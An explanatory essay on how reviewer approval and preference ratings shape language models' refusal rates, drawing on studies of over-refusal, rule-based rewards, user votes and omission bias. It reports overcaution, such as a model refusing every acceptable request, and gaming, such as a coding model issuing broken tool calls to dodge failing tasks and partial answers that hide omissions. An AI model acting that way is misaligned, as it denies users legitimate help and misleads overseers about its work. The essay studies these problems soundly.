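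Paired comparisons can also provide too little evidence, because only a pair with one refusal and one compliant answer shows which kind reviewers prefer. If a model refuses 97% of the time and the developer draws both answers from it, only about 6% of the pairs will be mixed. The developer can create more mixed pairs by writing compliant answers or taking them from another model.

Inaction is also attractive when it cannot be penalised. Jackson and colleagues originally threw out training examples in which their coding model had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command). The model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never lowered its reward. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as bad outcomes. The model also asked needless clarifying questions for a similar reason, and the original reward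 would never have made it worthwhile to start editing again.

Denrell and March found that learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely suffer less from the hot stove effect because they keep trying options that have gone badly. However, they also stick with options that really are bad. Raising λ involves a similar tradeoff, since the model keeps attempting more of the tasks that cautious reviewers wrongly vetoed, but also more of the tasks they were right to veto.

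### When approval data make a model bolder

The same formulas predict fewer refusals if refusing is rewarded less than acting. This can happen when the people who judge the answers are the ones who wanted them. A user who is refused goes without the help they asked for, whereas a paid reviewer who reads somebody else's request loses nothing. If users choose compliance over refusal 60% of the time, a model with a λ of 0.1 that started by refusing 10% of requests ends up refusing about 0.2%. That is an improvement if the requests are harmless, but if some of them are dangerous and the users want help anyway, the model learns from the approval data to provide it.

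In a related conjecture, Shapira and colleagues expect a model to learn more flattery if people rate answers to their own questions, since a rater who shares the mistake in a question will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. An independent rater avoids that problem but doesn't feel the consequences of a needless refusal. A developer who collects ratings from only one group may therefore reduce one bias but increase another.

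Reviewers who approve nearly everything can also make a model take more risks. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a model learned from such decisions under Jain's reward scheme, it would learn to run dangerous commands, because running one would earn 0.86 on average and staying silent would earn 0.25. The effect of frequent approval also depends on the reward for refusing. Ordinary users approved 97% of all permission prompts, but if refusals earned 0.98, a model that couldn't tell commands apart would earn more by refusing them all.

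A model can raise its approval rate by attempting less each time, without refusing more often. GitHub writes in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how much of the accepted code programmers kept. Acceptance rates alone would not have revealed the problem, because programmers have little reason to reject a suggestion that finishes an obvious line.

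The clearest argument for the opposite result comes from tests that give no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. They compare models to students who bluff in exams. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

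These are tests, not approval data, but developers use them to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would have rejected the safeguard.

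Kalai and colleagues propose giving a credit of *t* for abstaining and stating that credit in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. They show that this creates the same incentive as a penalty *L* for each wrong answer, with *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a missing one, *L* is 4 and *t* is 0.80, so the model should answer when its chance of being wrong is below 20%. In the earlier examples, the reviewer's approval threshold was also 0.20, and a fixed reward of 0.80 for refusing removed the excess refusals when reviewers judged by outcomes. A test that gives no credit for abstaining sets *t* at 0, which is equivalent to having no penalty for wrong answers. Reviewers who approve 98% of refusals in effect set *t* at 0.98, which makes a wrong answer 49 times as bad as a missing one.

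## Evidence from trained models

The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training are also reviewers, and they can approve refusals. According to the formulas for learning from approval data, even a mild preference for refusals among these raters could make a model refuse far more often. Checking this in a real model requires both the ratings and the model trained on them, but companies seldom publish the ratings. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, note that little is known about what these datasets contain, although the refusals in them strongly affect how a model behaves.

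### A model that refused everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes one such case in detail. OpenAI trained several versions of a chatbot, the largest about the size of GPT-4. It began with a version trained only to give helpful answers, using conversations in which nobody asked for anything dangerous.

To make the model safer, they collected about 6,700 further conversations. Some ended in a request the model should refuse, such as one for advice on committing a crime, and others in a request that only looked dangerous, such as one to classify a piece of hateful text. Reviewers with months of experience in similar work gathered four answers to each request and rated them from 1 to 7, following detailed instructions. If the model ought to refuse, a short, polite refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one earned less, and an answer with forbidden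 content earned a 1.

The first model trained on these ratings refused every acceptable request in the test set. Its safety score was perfect, but any model that refuses every request would get the same score.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to a gap in the data. The conversations contained roughly equal numbers of requests that should be refused and requests that should be fulfilled. The first kind came with a highly rated refusal, but only a third of the acceptable requests came with a poorly rated one. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. For most acceptable requests, the data compared only better and worse attempts to help and didn't show how a refusal should rank. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the model's training data, but they were enough to make it score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

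This could happen without timid reviewers. The model could have learned to refuse even if reviewers had given a low mark to every needless refusal they saw, because the answers to most acceptable requests included no refusal to mark down. The instructions had asked for varied answers without specifying how many should be refusals.

The researchers repaired the data by replacing one of the poorer answers to each acceptable request with a refusal from a list of about 50. Team members then compared the retrained model with two others, without knowing which model had written each answer.

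| What the model learned from | Answers free of forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness ratings and repaired human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on the repaired ratings still refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The paper doesn't establish why. The reviewers may have leaned towards refusal, the stock refusals may have been too unlike the ones the model wrote itself, or the reviewers may have judged acceptability differently from the researchers. Human labels agreed with an automatic classifier on only 85% of the training requests it marked as acceptable.

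Reinforcement learning seems to have increased any existing lean toward refusal. Among the medium-sized models, the one trained to imitate the reviewers' ideal answers refused about 11% of acceptable requests. After further training against the reward model, it refused about 25%. The formulas predict this kind of amplification, but where the original lean came from is still unclear.

### Replacing ratings with rules

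The third model in the table learned from rules that the developers had written down. A separate model, the grader, judged each answer against a list of simple statements, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer criticises the user". The total reward was

helpfulness score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ.

Most of the *φ* terms are the grader's probability that one of these statements is true of the answer, and each *w* is a weight. The developers fitted the weights so that a better answer under their policy would outscore a worse one by at least 1. If the model refused an acceptable request during training, it lost reward immediately, even if no reviewer had ever seen such a request refused. The people on the project had to label only 518 answers, to tune the grader's instructions.

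Rules could also correct a reward model that was already too cautious. When Mu and colleagues added rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, the medium-sized model's needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points, while its share of safe answers fell from about 99% to 96%. A developer can therefore undo much of the caution that comes from approval data without collecting more data.

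How well the rules work depends on how accurately the grader judges answers. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. Models trained with weaker graders refused more acceptable requests and were hardly any safer. The policy on which requests to refuse had not changed, so the extra refusals came from the graders' errors.

Whether the rules are better than the human ratings depends on how bad each type of error is. The evaluators' set had 283 acceptable requests and 70 that called for a refusal. On that mix, the rules lead to about 35 fewer needless refusals and about 10 more unsafe answers than the human ratings. The rules are therefore better unless an unsafe answer is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. With the earlier weights of 4 for an unsafe answer and 1 for a needless refusal, the model trained on human ratings would be slightly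 better.

Training on human ratings did make the model considerably safer. On 790 real user requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, the helpfulness-only model produced forbidden content about 31% of the time, the rule-trained model 4%, and the model trained on human ratings 0.2%. Ordinary traffic contains a much larger share of acceptable requests than the evaluators' set, which favours training on rules, but most of those requests also look less dangerous and are less likely to be refused.

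### Reviewers' leanings and developers' instructions

An earlier case at Anthropic offers more direct evidence about the reviewers. In 2022 the company trained an assistant on crowdworkers' judgements of which answers were helpful and which were harmful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Anthropic also did not select the workers for agreeing with one another.

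The resulting assistant was often evasive. In its Constitutional AI paper later that year, Anthropic attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. In this case, the approval data did contain a preference for holding back, and the model learned it.

This is good evidence for the second link in the argument, that reviewers' decisions shape the model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewers were afraid. Even without fear, reviewers who judge answers by how harmful they are will naturally favour evasive ones, because an answer with no content can do little harm.

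Constitutional AI replaced human judgements of harm with those of a model following written principles. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response still leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. If they are right, the change moved discretion from crowdworkers to the model without removing much of it.

Meta reported a related problem with Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. False refusals became more common as the company added safety data. The effect was milder in OpenAI's experiments, where a larger share of safety-related requests in training made the model safer but slightly more prone to refuse acceptable requests. Extra safety data can have this effect even if every judgement in it is correct, because the model sees more requests it should refuse and may not learn exactly how they differ from acceptable ones.

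OpenAI's experience mostly supports Lambert's view that developers set the balance. An omission in the instructions produced the model that refused everything, and the researchers could shift the balance by changing the proportion of requests to refuse or by adding rules. Anthropic's experience supports this view less clearly because its crowdworkers had so little guidance, although the developer also decided how much guidance to give them.

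The two accounts are compatible if reviewers' own leanings matter most where the instructions don't cover a case. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, for example, some reviewers preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to anyone in another country. The developers hadn't asked for this. Reviewers' caution or carelessness could enter the data in the same way.

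A direct test would randomly assign reviewers different penalties for wrongful approvals and wrongful vetoes, train otherwise identical models on their decisions, and compare how often those models refuse. None of these studies did that. The closest is Epping and colleagues' experiment with photographs of blood cells, in which changing the feedback that labellers received shifted their errors, and the image-recognition models inherited most of the shift. But the labellers weren't afraid of blame, and the models had no option to refuse.

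### Who dislikes a refusal

Approval data push a model in different directions depending on who supplies them. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared users' judgments with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The user votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch used a trained classifier to find the refusals in about 50,000 of these contests, then asked the two AI judges to evaluate the same pairs of answers.

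| Type of answer | Users: won / lost | GPT-4o: won / lost | Llama 3 70B: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% / 33% | 46% / 44% | 50% / 47% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% / 51% | 31% / 50% | 27% / 58% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% / 46% | 27% / 59% | 24% / 66% |

The model judges declared far fewer ties than users did, which raises all of their win rates. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% of the contests that users decided, 38% of those that GPT-4o decided, and 32% of those that Llama decided. For technical refusals, where a model says it lacks the necessary data or ability, the figures were 26%, 31% and 27%. The models were therefore more lenient than users mainly toward refusals that cited harm or ethics.

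Pasch suggests that the judges favour ethical refusals because their own developers trained them to refuse. If so, a company that replaces human raters with a model could pass that model's caution on to the models it trains. But even GPT-4o voted against ethical refusals more often than for them, so training on its verdicts would, on average, still push a model away from refusing, though less strongly than training on users' votes. The averages also combine refusals of dangerous requests with needless refusals, and Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right.

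*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that when human annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, model judges tended to favour the answer that complied. This is consistent with model judges rating refusals more favourably than users do, since a judge can do so and still prefer compliance, as the judges in Pasch's data did.

Users show their dislike of refusals in their behaviour as well as in their votes. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes fulfil a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such cases in the logs of 15 models to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. The data allowed 13 precise estimates. In seven, a refusal cut the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other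 six showed no clear effect.

These were older models, and the analysis covered only requests with some sign of risk. Continuing a conversation also isn't the same as approving of it. In one group of conversations, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the refused request. And when a refusal drives away someone who wanted help with a crime, no one else is worse off. Even so, a company that trained its model to keep people talking would be rewarding it for refusing less.

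*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people were more satisfied even with hallucinated answers than with refusals in which the model said it was unable to answer. Users' ratings can therefore reward a model for guessing, as tests that give no credit for abstaining do. When refusals were infrequent in the study, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

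### Answers that refuse without appearing to

A model can also give part of what the user wants. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to play users with a particular motive. For example, one participant might ask a chatbot for classic jokes to put in a light-hearted book, and another might ask for them to offend a particular group. Each participant rated eight answers that GPT-4o had written in advance in one of five styles: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something safer, partial compliance, and full compliance. A partially compliant answer gave general information on the topic without usable details, and didn't mention that anything was missing.

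Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Partial compliance came second and bare refusal last. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as bare refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues then had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, evaluate the same five styles of answer. The models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the styles that held something back, and several ranked bare refusal first when the motive was malicious. The researchers think this helps explain why the nine language models they tested rarely gave partial answers.

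This mismatch with users is real, but it is not clear evidence that reward models are too cautious. On requests that looked harmless, most of the models preferred full or partial compliance when the motive was benign and refusals when it was malicious, which is roughly what a developer would want. The models also differed from one another, and on requests that looked dangerous, two of them ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Partial answers are vague by design, so a reward model that penalizes vagueness will give them lower scores even if it has no aversion to risk.

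Partial compliance also has a drawback that the participants' ratings would not capture. A user who receives a bare refusal knows that something is missing and can complain or ask elsewhere, but one who receives a deliberately incomplete answer may think it is the best the model can do. If the request was harmless, the incomplete answer is a wrongful veto, and approval data that reward such answers would make over-refusal harder to detect.

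Together, these studies make it unlikely that ordinary users taught chatbots to refuse too much. Users vote heavily against refusals, even some that are justified. The pressure to refuse must come from elsewhere, such as paid raters judging harm, model judges, or the safety data and rules that developers add.

### Careless raters and harm ratings

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that suggests careless ratings make a model less cautious. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. One might expect the opposite effect, since an inattentive rater could react to an alarming word and miss the harmless context.

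Researchers looked for pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The typical annotator was inconsistent on over a third of the similar pairs they had rated. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing.

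The inconsistent annotators also gave harm ratings that were about 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the average rating rose and the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

If a developer cleaned the data this way and then trained a model to refuse whatever the majority called harmful, the model would probably refuse more. Approval fatigue has a similar effect. A routine decision about data quality can therefore change a model's threshold for refusing as much as any reviewer's attitude to risk can.

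The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, since someone who gave every request a score of 100 would also be perfectly consistent. People who rate most requests near the top of a scale have less room to vary than people who use the middle, so some of the link between consistency and high ratings could come from the scale itself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and did not train one to test this.

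### Omission bias in language models

Language models can also show omission bias, in some cases more strongly than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. In the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. The others, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, set costs and benefits against a moral rule. In these, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than the people.

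A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the questions and found another bias, in which most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was put. People did not show this tendency. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and found both biases in the models again.

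These biases matter for AI models that act as reviewers. Both favour the veto when the question is "Should this command run?" If the question were "Should this command be blocked?", the tendency to say "no" would favour approval. A developer could therefore put both questions to a model reviewer about the same commands and count how often its decision changes. However, the dilemmas are very different from code review, and a reviewer built for that purpose may not share these biases. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, seldom blocks ordinary actions.

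Cheung and colleagues also looked for the cause of these biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). One had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Another had also been fine-tuned, or trained further, to make it a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had instead been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

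The comparison indicates that something about turning this model into a chatbot produced the biases. They did not come directly from the text the model first learned from, and whether fine-tuning produces them depends on the data. Maier told Dolan that the cause was training the model towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

That process includes example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and safety data, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Raters with a mild omission bias may have preferred answers that recommended inaction, and training may have amplified that preference. But that would not easily explain the yes–no bias, because the human participants didn't have it. A model might instead have picked it up from the many refusals in its safety data, which teach it to respond to anything morally troubling with some form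 of "no". The bias would then be a by-product of safety training, not the result of anyone's judgement of risk. The tests covered one family of models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Measuring and reducing over-refusal

Lambert writes that over-refusal has become less prominent as developers have gained more control over their models and built tests for over-refusal. One of these tests, XSTest, contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

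Results on a single test can be misleading. OpenAI's model trained on the repaired human ratings refused only 4.5% of the XSTest requests. It refused about 15% of the acceptable requests in OpenAI's own evaluation, although most of those came from XSTest. If it refused the XSTest requests at a similar rate in both, it must have refused around 40% of the others, which were real user requests that an automatic filter had flagged and the evaluators judged acceptable. A model can therefore learn to answer harmless questions about killing a Python process and still refuse many acceptable requests that are borderline.

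The form of the refusals in the training examples can matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% of the harmless requests in XSTest when its training examples contained only the statement, and with 81% when they contained only the rationale. Adding the statement to the rationale lowered compliance from 81% to 52%.

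Two other models showed similar gains. There was a small drawback, as Llama's compliance with one set of malicious requests rose from 1% to 6%, though its compliance with another harmful set stayed at 6%. A plausible explanation for the gains is that a model can learn to produce a stock phrase whenever a request contains a suspicious word, but has to identify something wrong with the request to write a rationale.

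Other recent methods change what the model is rewarded for. In 2025 OpenAI described a form of training that judges whether the model's answer is safe, instead of whether the user's request looks dangerous. This encourages the model to help as much as it safely can. Developers have also trained models to reason about a request before answering it, but in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that this only partly works. In the open models they examined, the reasoning was often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway.

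The proposed remedy is to reward the reasoning and the answer separately. When a request is harmful, the model earns one reward, up to a limit, for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning, and another for a safe answer. When a request is harmless, it earns a reward for being helpful. The idea is that working out what a dangerous reading of a request would involve helps the model recognise a harmless one.

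Kim and Kumar tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their score combined the share of attacks the model resisted with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered. Trained with the new method, the model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 when it was trained only on the safety of its answers to harmful requests and the helpfulness of its answers to harmless ones. An earlier model more than four times the size scored 0.909.

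The gain is modest, and the scoring is lenient because it uses the quadratic mean of the two shares (the square root of the average of their squares). A model that resisted every attack by refusing every request would still score 0.71. The method also deliberately fills the model's reasoning with harmful material, so it is a poor fit for any product that shows users the reasoning.
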